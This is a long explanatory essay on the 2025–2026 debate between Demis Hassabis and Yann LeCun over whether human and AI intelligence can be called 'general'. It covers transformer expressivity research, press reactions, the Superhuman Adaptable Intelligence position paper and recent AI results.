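Most LLMs are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token can gather information from other tokens through a process called attention. A long problem gets no more layers than a short one, which limits what a transformer can work out in a single pass.

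Suppose someone shuffles five cups and writes down every move. A person could work out where each cup ends up by following the moves one at a time. Theorists widely believe that a transformer that answers immediately cannot do this reliably for lists of every length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes transformers that answer immediately as "far from Turing-complete". Such transformers can solve only problems in TC0, a fairly small class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple logical operations, however long the input.

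The limits change if the model can write out intermediate results before it answers, a technique known as chain of thought. It can write down the positions of the cups after each move and work out the next move from there. These notes serve the same purpose as paper does for the brain in LeCun's example. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that the model can track the cups using a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input.

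How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it is allowed to take. The first four rows below come from Merrill and Sabharwal, and the last comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

| Growth in the number of steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens of input, roughly | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
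| Logarithmic | 10 | At most slightly more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape can compute |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if steps grow with the square of the length | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs show how to make a transformer simulate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To read the current square, it adds up the past movements to locate the head. It then finds the last time the head was in the same place and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

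*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) traces such proofs back to 1996, when researchers proved that recurrent networks, an older design, were Turing complete. The first proofs for transformers assumed a form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring tokens, whereas working models blend information from all of them. In November 2025, a month before Hassabis's post, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues published the first proof for transformers with the kind of attention working models use, in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*.

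Hassabis was right about transformers if they have unlimited room for intermediate steps, but real models don't. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a model can process at once. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a construction that needs roughly one token for each step of the Turing machine, so a model with that limit would run out of room after about 256,000 steps. An ordinary processor carries out that many instructions in less than a thousandth of a second. A model that can save notes elsewhere escapes this limit but is still slow. Merrill and Sabharwal say that even a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for a large transformer, and LeCun raised the same objection about brains.

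Transformers also can't necessarily learn everything they could compute. The proofs show that suitable settings exist, but not that training would find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this question for models that learn from short problems and then face longer ones. With a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking each token's position, models that reliably handle the longer problems are confined to TC0 again, even if they write out intermediate steps.

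Kraus and colleagues also found a way around this barrier by giving each square of the tape its own label and recording only changes to its contents. Under idealised assumptions about training, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine this way, as long as the supply of labels grows with the problem. In their experiments, ordinary transformers failed to apply what they had learned to longer problems, including the odd-or-even problem described above, but the new format improved the results. Jiang and colleagues reached a similarly favourable conclusion by giving models a richer way to represent the distance between tokens.

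This research addresses the step Hassabis left out, from what a model can compute in principle to what it can learn. Two transformers can both be Turing complete while only one can learn to use that power, and the difference may depend on how they write out their intermediate steps. Turing completeness alone is therefore weak evidence of what a foundation model will learn.

### Chess, science and the 747

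Hassabis answered LeCun's chess example by pointing out that people invented the game, along with science and the 747. He granted that Magnus Carlsen does not play perfectly, because Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But he found it "incredible" what Carlsen and everyone else can do with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Chess is weak evidence that human intelligence is general, because its inventors could design a game that suits human minds. Science and aircraft are better evidence, because nobody designed electrons or the flow of air over a wing to be easy to understand, and understanding them played no part in early humans' survival. If people could adapt only to tasks that evolution prepared them for, it would be hard to explain how they developed science or built aircraft.

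However, these successes do not show how many other problems are beyond human understanding. They were also collective achievements. No individual brain could have designed a 747, which took thousands of engineers, a long tradition of mathematics and many instruments. Hassabis's claim was about brains, but institutions and tools deserve part of the credit. Chollet accepts that people become more general by working together and using external aids, but he considers the gain "incremental" and the result still far from universal.

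Yudkowsky would give the individual mind more credit. In his 2017 essay, Chollet asked whether a human brain in the body of an octopus would ever learn to control eight limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that controls movement might not, but that people at a console could probably learn to steer a robot octopus, much as they learn to drive cars and fly planes.

The same reply applies to LeCun's example of a scrambled optic nerve, because a mind with highly specialised parts can still find general ways around their limits. The visual cortex might never adapt to the shuffled signals, but an engineer could build a device to put them back in order.

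### Chollet's middle position

Two years after denying that general intelligence exists, Chollet took a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. Evolution favoured adaptability, so people can do far more than their ancestors needed to. But human bodies would not survive on Venus or in most of the universe. Chollet thinks the mind is similar, and calls people general only "in a limited sense".

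Chollet supports this with an example that isolates specialisation better than chess does. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. The map and the number of points are the same, so limited memory does not explain the difference. He suggests that people rely on abilities that evolved for navigation. People also struggle with puzzles in four dimensions, although they cope well in two.

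Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found new strategies that reliably beat it and that it could not adapt to.

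Like LeCun, Chollet makes efficiency part of the definition. But he is mainly concerned with how much experience a learner needs, while LeCun's reply to Hassabis was about the resources needed to compute an answer. Chollet also insists that anyone who calls a system general should say what range of tasks they mean. He chooses human tasks and rejects universal intelligence as a goal.

Chollet's approach also has problems. He tests it with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure a talent for one type of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Choosing human tasks as the range also favours people, which is LeCun's complaint about the word "general".

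### Which of Hassabis's claims stand?

Hassabis was right that every finite learner must specialise to some degree, and that people have mastered problems very different from those their brains evolved to solve. He was also right that brains and foundation models could in theory carry out any computation if they had unlimited paper or its equivalent. LeCun had already conceded this for brains.

Human brains are "extremely general" compared with the brains of other animals or with a chess computer, but not if the standard is every possible function or the best performance any machine could achieve. Hassabis did not specify the range of tasks his claim covers.

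Turing completeness does not imply that a general system can learn anything computable. Hassabis needs the more modest claim that brains and foundation models can learn most things worth learning from a realistic amount of experience. Human history supports this claim for people, at least when they work together. The mathematics does not establish whether it is true of foundation models, and only their performance on unfamiliar tasks can show this.

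## How did researchers and commentators react?

Most public reaction concerned the argument between Hassabis and LeCun, and very little concerned Musk. Several headlines named him because of his post, but he had given no reasons for anyone to answer. Few researchers outside the dispute replied in public. Journalists and essayists disagreed about who was right, and some people thought the two men were only arguing about a word.

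### Musk in the headlines

The Deep View ran the headline "Demis vs. LeCun: Who do we believe on AGI?" in the week of LeCun's podcast, days before Hassabis and Musk posted about the dispute on X. It compared LeCun's remarks with those Hassabis had made on a separate podcast, where he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that Google needed to combine its language, image and world models into "one big model". Hassabis said this model might be a candidate for "proto-AGI".

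After 22 December, some outlets focused on Musk. Benzinga, which covers financial markets, began its headline "Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis". The story has two short paragraphs on Musk, then summarises what the two researchers wrote. It then moves away from whether human intelligence is general, listing forecasts of when AGI will arrive, including those of Ben Mann of Anthropic (by 2028) and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt (between 2028 and 2030), and ending with a ranking of Google's shares.

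The Federal, an Indian news site, named only the researchers in its headline, *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash over meaning of 'general intelligence'*, and mentioned Musk in the line underneath. Particle.news credited Musk with "boosting public attention to the dispute". He probably did, since he has a huge following on X, but The Decoder covered the argument in more detail than Benzinga did without mentioning him.

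Reporters differed on whether Musk's intervention was unexpected. Analytics Insight's *AGI Debate Heats Up as Hassabis, LeCun Clash* called it "surprising" and said that he "resoundingly supported" Hassabis, which seems to overstate a three-word endorsement. The Federal wrote that it was no surprise the exchange had drawn him in.

More seriously, some coverage misstated the subject of the dispute. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* describes the dispute in its headline as being over whether AI can achieve human-level intelligence, and The Federal's report opens in much the same way. In fact, both men expect AI to reach that level. The mistake also changes what Musk seems to have endorsed. Crypto India Magazine follows his three words with his belief that superintelligent AI is inevitable, which makes his post read like a prediction about AI, although Hassabis had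 written mostly about brains.

### What journalists made of the argument

The Decoder presented both cases but leaned towards Hassabis because "betting against Deepmind hasn't paid off". DeepMind's record is a fair reason to take its plans seriously, but it is not evidence that the human brain is general. If anything, part of that record helps LeCun, whose main example of human specialisation is how badly people play chess and Go. The Decoder notes that machines now play both games far better than people, largely thanks to DeepMind.

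The Decoder also connected the exchange to an earlier, rather emotional debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher. Brown argued that the simple rule of predicting the next token, applied at very large scale, gives rise to a complexity that people perceive as understanding. LeCun replied that LLMs alone would not lead to AGI, and that the industry had repeatedly convinced itself it was on the right track and then got stuck. But that debate was about LLMs, and it isn't clear that Hassabis agrees with Brown about them, given what he said at Davos a month later.

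The Deep View was more sympathetic to LeCun. It argued that nobody expects the singer Ariana Grande to be an astrophysicist, or the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson to star in *Wicked*, and asked why anyone should build a system that could do both. This confuses two kinds of specialisation. LeCun's claim is about limits that all humans share because of how they evolved, whereas Grande and Tyson differ because they spent their lives practising different things. The same kind of brain can produce a pop star or an astrophysicist, which, if anything, supports Hassabis. A commenter had already made the distinction by describing people as "capable of learning anything not everything" in an older LessWrong thread, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*.

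Sullivan, writing in *Fast Company*'s newsletter before Hassabis replied, reported that "lots of people in AI and neuroscience" disagreed with LeCun. He named none of them, so the extent of the disagreement is unclear. By his account, they argued that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a "machine savant" such as a calculator. Sullivan said he did not know who was right. The calculator comparison shows that generality comes in degrees and that people have much more of it than most machines. LeCun could accept that and still say that people fall far short of full generality.

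### Researchers outside the dispute

Several researchers who often write about what intelligence is, including Chollet, Gary Marcus and Ben Goertzel, are not known to have replied publicly to the December exchange. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, did debate the question with LeCun. Others were working on the same problem without addressing either man, and their work shows that little follows from agreeing with Hassabis about the word "general".

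At the University of California, San Diego, a group led by Eddy Keming Chen argued in 2026 that general intelligence requires real competence across many domains, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual human has either. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the work for the university, Chen thinks the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". Hassabis had made a similar complaint about LeCun. But Chen's group concluded that current LLMs are already generally intelligent, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence", while Hassabis was saying at Davos that AI was "nowhere near" human level. The word "insofar" lets the group avoid LeCun's question of whether humans are general, because their conclusion about LLMs doesn't apply if he is right that humans are not.

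Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, rejected claims that AGI has arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he co-wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in response to an essay in *Nature*, argues that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are often easy to game, with the real-world flexibility that has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

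### Two essays

The most direct answer to LeCun, *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, appeared on 17 December 2025, five days before Hassabis posted. It argues that LeCun reaches his conclusion by changing, without saying so, the range of problems he judges people on. That range is ordinarily something like the problems a creature might meet in this world, but LeCun widens it to every possible problem in every possible universe, a test that no finite mind could pass.

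The essay then distinguishes universality, or competence at every task, from generality, the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction. Hassabis drew much the same distinction but supported it with Turing machines, whereas the essay relies on two things people observably do. They can replace their picture of the world when it fails, instead of just adjusting it. They also reason with symbols, proofs and tools, which can take them well past their intuitions. For example, anyone who knows some algebra can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, even though hardly anyone can visualise one.

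This is a better argument than the one from Turing machines because it is about learning, but it does not show how far learning can go. It is an open question whether people can keep revising their ideas indefinitely or eventually reach a limit built into the brain, and LeCun could say that people would not notice reaching such a limit.

The same essayist had used the distinction six months before December, in *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025), to argue against the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch holds that the ability to explain anything separates AGI from narrow AI, and that specialised abilities count for almost nothing beside it. The essay argues that intelligence lies on a continuum, with chess engines near one end and an ideal explainer, which no finite system could be, at the other. Humans fall in between, "profoundly general but biologically constrained". This supports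 Hassabis's view that people are general, but casts doubt on his suggestion that they could learn anything computable.

Silva writes in *AGI Beefs* that both men were "having the wrong argument entirely". He thinks they wrongly assume that intelligence is a function that turns inputs into outputs and can be measured, copied and scaled up. Silva regards it as a process, the continuous history of a particular piece of matter interacting with its surroundings. Copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would therefore yield only a snapshot. He thinks software could probably be general, but only if it kept learning, responded to an environment in real time and had something at stake.

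His criticism applies well to LeCun's argument, which relies on counting functions, but less well to Hassabis, who was talking about what a system can learn over time. He also overlooks the rest of LeCun's view. The Decoder reports that on the podcast, LeCun described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which an agent does in an environment.

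Silva's main evidence against LLMs is out of date. He wrote that they fail Chollet's ARC puzzles because they compress patterns in their training data without understanding them. The best models now solve most of these puzzles, so either compression can produce the kind of abstraction Silva had in mind, or the puzzles do not test for it.

### Is the dispute only about words?

LeCun was the first to say that the disagreement was "largely semantic", a view Benzinga reported. A reader of thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, used the same idea against him, suggesting the reply "Now you're just arguing definitions". The reader argued that people have some capability that other animals lack, whatever it is called, and that AI may one day have a more powerful version, which would be very dangerous. The reader was not reassured by the point that human intelligence is specialised for the physical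 world, because AI would operate there too.

The view that Hassabis and LeCun disagree only about the word "general" is largely correct when applied to human beings. Without that word, they agree about what a brain could compute in theory, and they agree that it is specialised in practice and that machines will eventually match people. The view is less convincing when applied to AI, because Hassabis extended his argument to foundation models and LeCun's concession covered only brains.

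Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, also blame terminology more than evidence for much of the wider disagreement about AGI. But they argue that taking human intelligence as the model of generality is "fundamentally misguided". If they are right, a laboratory that aims to reproduce human abilities has chosen the wrong target, so the disagreement is about more than wording.

The choice of target affects what researchers build, although less directly than LeCun's language might suggest. In the Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, he rejected the term AGI and immediately listed what machines need instead, including world models and consistent memory. By December, he was raising $585 million for a company to build such models, according to a *Financial Times* report that Sullivan cites. But Hassabis also wanted world models, as part of his "one big model", and someone could adopt LeCun's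 vocabulary and still put all their money into LLMs. LeCun's case against relying on LLMs depends on what they can learn from text, and defining "general" won't settle that factual question.

The definition of general intelligence affects which AI systems count as more advanced. Suppose one system can do nearly everything an office worker can, about as well, but is slow to learn anything else. Another cannot hold a conversation, but within days it learns to design proteins and computer chips better than any person. By Hassabis's usual definition of AGI, which requires human cognitive abilities, the first system is much closer to the goal. LeCun and his co-authors would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, and by that standard the second is ahead. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports their complaint that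 a definition limited to human capabilities isn't general. A laboratory with enough money to develop only one of the two systems would have to choose between the two standards.

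## How did LeCun and his co-authors answer Musk and Hassabis in 2026?

LeCun and three co-authors replied that humans are neither universal nor general, even in Hassabis's sense of "general". They also argued that AGI is a poor goal for the field under any of its usual definitions. Instead, they proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is about how quickly a system can learn new tasks. Their reply doesn't fully address Hassabis's argument, and SAI is close to what he calls general intelligence.

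### The paper and its authors

Judah Goldfeder, the lead author, is a PhD candidate at Columbia University. He appeared on The Information Bottleneck two weeks before LeCun did. The podcast's listing describes him as a student researcher at Google, whose AI laboratory Hassabis runs. Philippe Wyder works at the startup Distyl. LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, who co-hosts the podcast, list New York University as their affiliation.

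Goldfeder and colleagues wrote a position paper, which argues for a view and reports no experiments. They defend five numbered positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Nobody agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should pursue SAI.

In June 2026 the preprint server still listed only the original version of Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, dated 27 February. Varlotta's favourable essay *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was* (2026) describes the paper as not yet peer-reviewed.

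### The reply to the December posts

The reply is three paragraphs long and cites both posts from 22 December. The authors attribute the charge of confusing general with universal intelligence to both Musk and Hassabis, although Musk wrote only "Demis is right". When they discuss the meaning of "general intelligence", they refer to the term "as Demis is using it" and do not mention Musk again.

LeCun and his co-authors accept that general intelligence and universal intelligence are different concepts, and they understand Hassabis's general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They deny having confused the two, because they claim that "humans are not capable of either of these things".

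Hassabis never said that people were universally intelligent, so the authors contradict him only when they deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They then repeat the conclusion of LeCun's counting argument.

Hassabis's definition assumes that the learner has enough time and memory, so pointing out that real learners have limited amounts of both does not refute it. The authors would have to show that a definition of generality should take such limits into account, but they say only that the question of Turing completeness "is missing the point". LeCun had made a better case in December, when he argued that a fair judgement of a mind's generality must include its efficiency.

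The authors may still be right that people are not general in Hassabis's literal sense. Any learner that a computer could simulate will fail to predict some computable sequence, however much time and memory it has. This argument refutes Hassabis's claim even if his assumption is granted, but the paper does not include it.

The Decoder misreported the reply, writing that the brain covers a tiny fraction of possible problems "even under idealized conditions". The authors wrote "under real constraints". The Decoder's wording makes LeCun appear to take back his December concession about what a brain could do in theory.

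### Two reasons for calling people general

Just before the reply, Goldfeder and colleagues discuss two reasons people give for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can already do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. The authors consider both reasons circular, because the people who give them define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general.

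LeCun and his co-authors dispute the idea that ordinary adults are general, pointing out that most people cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. This is a weak objection, since grandmasters and Beethoven are human too. The examples show that skills take talent and training, as anyone who believes in human adaptability would expect.

LeCun and his co-authors take adaptability more seriously and admit it is close to their own idea of SAI. They object only to calling human adaptation general, because people cannot learn to do well at many tasks that evolution did not prepare them for. Here they disagree with Hassabis only about how far human adaptability extends.

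The blogger Jeff Jarvis, whose comments appear in *Posts about AGI*, called the paper "excellent" but made the same mistake The Deep View made in December. He took it to mean that each person is good at some things and incompetent at others, but the authors write about limits that everyone shares.

### Sorting the definitions of AGI

The authors sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is, distinguishing four ranges. The table below follows their descriptions and adds the sense of "general intelligence" that Hassabis used in December.

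| Range of tasks | The system can do them | The system can learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's general intelligence |
| Anything important | | SAI |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis's definition of AGI | Chollet's definition of intelligence |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's definition of AGI | |

Hassabis appears twice because his definition of AGI is narrower than the sense of "general" that he defended in December.

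The authors considered a third question, whether the system has subjective experience. They left it out because no test could show that a machine lacked such experience, so the question would not help engineers measure progress.

### Three tests for a definition

The authors say a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable. Feasible means that the goal could be reached in theory. Consistent means that a definition that claims to be general must be general, and assessable means that there is a clear way to measure progress.

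LeCun and his co-authors list seven definitions and give one reason why each fails, though they note that some fail for several. They call four inconsistent, two not feasible and one not assessable. The list contains only six different definitions, because OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", appears twice. In one row they credit it to Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, and call it inconsistent. In another they credit it to OpenAI and say that nobody could assess it, because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

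Hassabis's definition of AGI fails the consistency test for two reasons. It covers only what humans can do, and it seems to leave out physical abilities such as walking, because it mentions only cognitive tasks. The second criticism is stronger. If Moravec's paradox is right, moving around a cluttered room is one of the hardest things people do, so a definition based on human ability should probably include it.

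The complaint about humans holds only if "general" means "covering everything", which it rarely does in ordinary English. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to specialists. Hassabis's definition is consistent in this ordinary sense, and inconsistent only if "general" has the meaning he gave it in December.

LeCun and his co-authors argue that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence fails the feasibility test because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. It would have to divide its energy among too many tasks. A learner with 1,000 units of energy can spend 100 on each of ten tasks, but only a thousandth of a unit on each of a million.

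This argument assumes that the learner divides its energy equally among tasks and that learning one task never helps with another. Equal division would be a bad strategy under Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives more weight to simple environments. Their definition is also a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

Legg and Hutter have since used it as a scale themselves, in a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report places AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at different points on a continuum of intelligence. At the far end is a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that real systems can only approximate.

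Genewein and colleagues also point out that this ideal agent is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the method used to train an LLM, not with the finished model. This undermines Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn how that environment works before it can collect many rewards.

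The list of definitions also omits the one that psychologists use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to research on human intelligence tests, where the term already has a definition. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence. This definition compares people with one another, so it does not matter that a computer could beat them all at chess. It also gives LeCun no reason to concede to Hassabis, because it does not cover what people could learn beyond the tasks in the tests.

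### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly an agent learns new skills and tasks. A system that cannot play the violin today could still qualify if it would surpass the best violinists after training.

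This is more ambitious than Hassabis's definition of AGI and closer to Musk's, because it requires a machine to surpass people, not just match them.

The authors say that SAI most resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is also about how efficiently a system learns. They disagree with him that human intelligence is "general", even in a limited sense, and that progress should be measured against humans. They note that systems can surpass people without imitating them, for example by playing against themselves. But their own definition also compares systems with humans, because it requires a system to outperform people at every human task.

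A few weeks earlier, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, had questioned such comparisons in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others. Such a machine could transform science and still fall short of SAI if it could never learn to outdo people at a few human tasks.

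The authors argue that speed of learning is easier to assess than performance, because nobody has to test every skill. But someone still has to choose which skills to time. Suppose one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new language in 100 hours, while another needs ten hours for each. The first learns the game faster and the second learns the language faster, so their overall ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

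Previous experience also affects the result. A system that has practised many similar games will learn the next one quickly, whether or not it is good at learning. Chollet's definition accounts for a system's previous knowledge and experience, but the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues propose does not. They come closer to his definition in their discussion, where they mention efficiency under realistic limits on resources.

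LeCun and his co-authors also leave "utility" undefined. They needed a condition like it to exclude endless pointless tasks. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria but consider the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. Varlotta objects that replacing generality with utility only moves the problem elsewhere.

The choice decides which tasks count. Factoring very large numbers had little practical use until the 1970s, when cryptographers began to rely on its difficulty. A definition based on economic value would have excluded the task before then and included it afterwards, although the task had not changed.

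Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar restriction. Readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of "current and future human interest", or give those tasks more weight. They do not cite the SAI paper, but either change would bring Legg and Hutter's scale much closer to it. The word "future" covers the factoring example, but someone would have to predict what people will care about.

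### Proteins and laundry

LeCun and his co-authors first argue for specialisation from biology and business. An animal suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any one of them, and companies that do a job badly lose out to those that do it well. The authors expect AI systems to face the same pressure. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a learner succeeds by fitting the particular problem it faces.

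A more specific argument concerns negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model a little at a time. If learning to fold proteins requires raising one of these numbers by 0.3 and learning to fold laundry requires lowering it by 0.2, the number rises by only 0.1. The model improves at proteins more slowly than it would have otherwise, and gets worse at laundry. LeCun and his co-authors acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help if the tasks have enough in common.

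Their main example is AlphaFold, the program from Hassabis's laboratory that predicts protein structures. Its designers chose the training data and architecture for that one problem. They conclude that "the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our ..."

They reconcile this with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods exploiting more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. As computers improve, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the authors think such a model would still do better if it specialized in proteins.

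Natnael Getahun (2026), in a blog post of 8 March headed "Immediate Thoughts", agreed that human intelligence is specialised but rejected the argument about AI. He argued that an animal cannot easily change its environment or its body, whereas engineers can give a model more computing power or a new architecture. He would rather engineers worked on reducing negative transfer, because building a separate system for every need would take a long time. He responded to the line about laundry by asking, "If it's cheap and really good at both tasks, why not?"

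Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", but this answer weakens their conclusion. A model could do this by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Some large models already work this way, and the authors count them as evidence for specialisation. By that reasoning, a model that excelled at folding both proteins and laundry would also be evidence for specialisation, and it is hard to see what result could count against their view. Such a model would also be the single AI for both jobs that they warn against in the line about laundry.

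AlphaFold raises a further difficulty, because it is an excellent specialist but does not meet the paper's own definition of SAI. It cannot learn chess or French, so it would score very badly on a measure of how quickly a system learns new tasks. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that AlphaFold is not superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain. Although the paper's title recommends specialisation, its definition requires a very general learner, since a system that could learn to outdo people at every human task would need an extraordinarily broad capacity to learn, even if each trained copy then specialised.

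### The case for world models

The authors think world models and self-supervised learning are promising routes to SAI. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict hidden parts of its data, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. The authors want models to predict a compressed description of what will happen next rather than every pixel of a video, which would waste effort on unimportant detail.

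LeCun is pursuing this approach at AMI Labs. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he explained why he had left Meta to build world models and why he considers LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In *Posts about AGI*, Jarvis recommends the SAI paper as a clear account of the company's philosophy.

Someone could accept SAI as a goal without accepting LeCun's way of reaching it. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI does not dictate an architecture. They also acknowledge that self-supervised learning led to the rise of GPT models, so it can't be a reason to prefer world models to LLMs.

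Their specific objection to LLMs is that errors accumulate as the text gets longer. They cite a 2024 lecture in which LeCun gave the formula P = (1 − e)^n, where P is the chance that the whole answer is correct, e is the chance of a mistake at each token and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about one chance in 23,000.

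The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never correct one. A model that tests and fixes its work does not fit these assumptions. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That would be practically impossible if a single wrong token ruined everything after it.

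### What is left of the disagreement

LeCun and Hassabis both value the ability to learn new things over a fixed list of skills. Hassabis calls a system general if it could eventually learn anything computable. LeCun and his co-authors would replace "anything computable" with "anything useful" and "eventually" with "quickly". These changes help anyone who wants to measure progress, since nobody can wait indefinitely for a system to learn. But they do not show that "general" is the wrong word for a system that could eventually learn anything computable.

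LeCun and his co-authors answer that semantics matter when a whole field is choosing its goal. They fear that people who believe humans are general will try to copy humans and neglect useful tasks that humans cannot do. That concern is reasonable for definitions of AGI that stop at human ability. It applies less to Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold to do something people could not, and whose researchers now discuss systems that far surpass human experts.

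The two sides still disagree about the practical question of how many systems to build. Hassabis has spoken of combining Google's models into "one big model", while LeCun and his co-authors want a variety of specialised systems, which engineers could combine where necessary. Even on this question their positions are similar. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI societies could train copies of a system as specialists and run them in large numbers as needed. The protein specialist and the laundry specialist would then be different AIs, as LeCun and his co-authors recommend, but both could have started as copies of the same general model.

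## Do the AI systems of 2026 support either side?

The AI systems of 2026 provide little evidence about whether "general" is the right word, but they do test LeCun's separate claim that LLMs will never reach human level. No benchmark could refute his view of the word, because he expects machines to match people in every domain where people are good, and he would call such a machine a human-level specialist.

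LeCun's claim about LLMs is a broad prediction. On The Information Bottleneck, he described the industry's usual plan: train LLMs on more synthetic data, hire thousands of people to correct them, and refine the reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. He said that this was "just never going to work", so success by any of those methods would count against him.

The results also matter for Hassabis's argument, which he had extended from brains to foundation models. Tests can show whether such models learn unfamiliar things well, which cannot be inferred from Turing completeness.

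### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

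In April, LeCun had told an audience that current systems manipulate language and "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That explanation does not cover this case, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps however fluently they are written.

The proof's length is further evidence against LeCun's argument that errors accumulate, because Lean rejects invalid steps, which mathematicians and models can then correct.

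Claude's share of the credit is less clear. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work over several months. Marcus concludes from the need for that guidance that AGI has not arrived.

Mathematics also suits the way companies train these models, because a computer can check the answers. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover many tasks, but a correct answer is harder to define for comforting a child or tidying a room.

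### Unfamiliar games

Testing whether a model can cope with something new comes closer to LeCun's own idea of intelligence. In May he suggested that current LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

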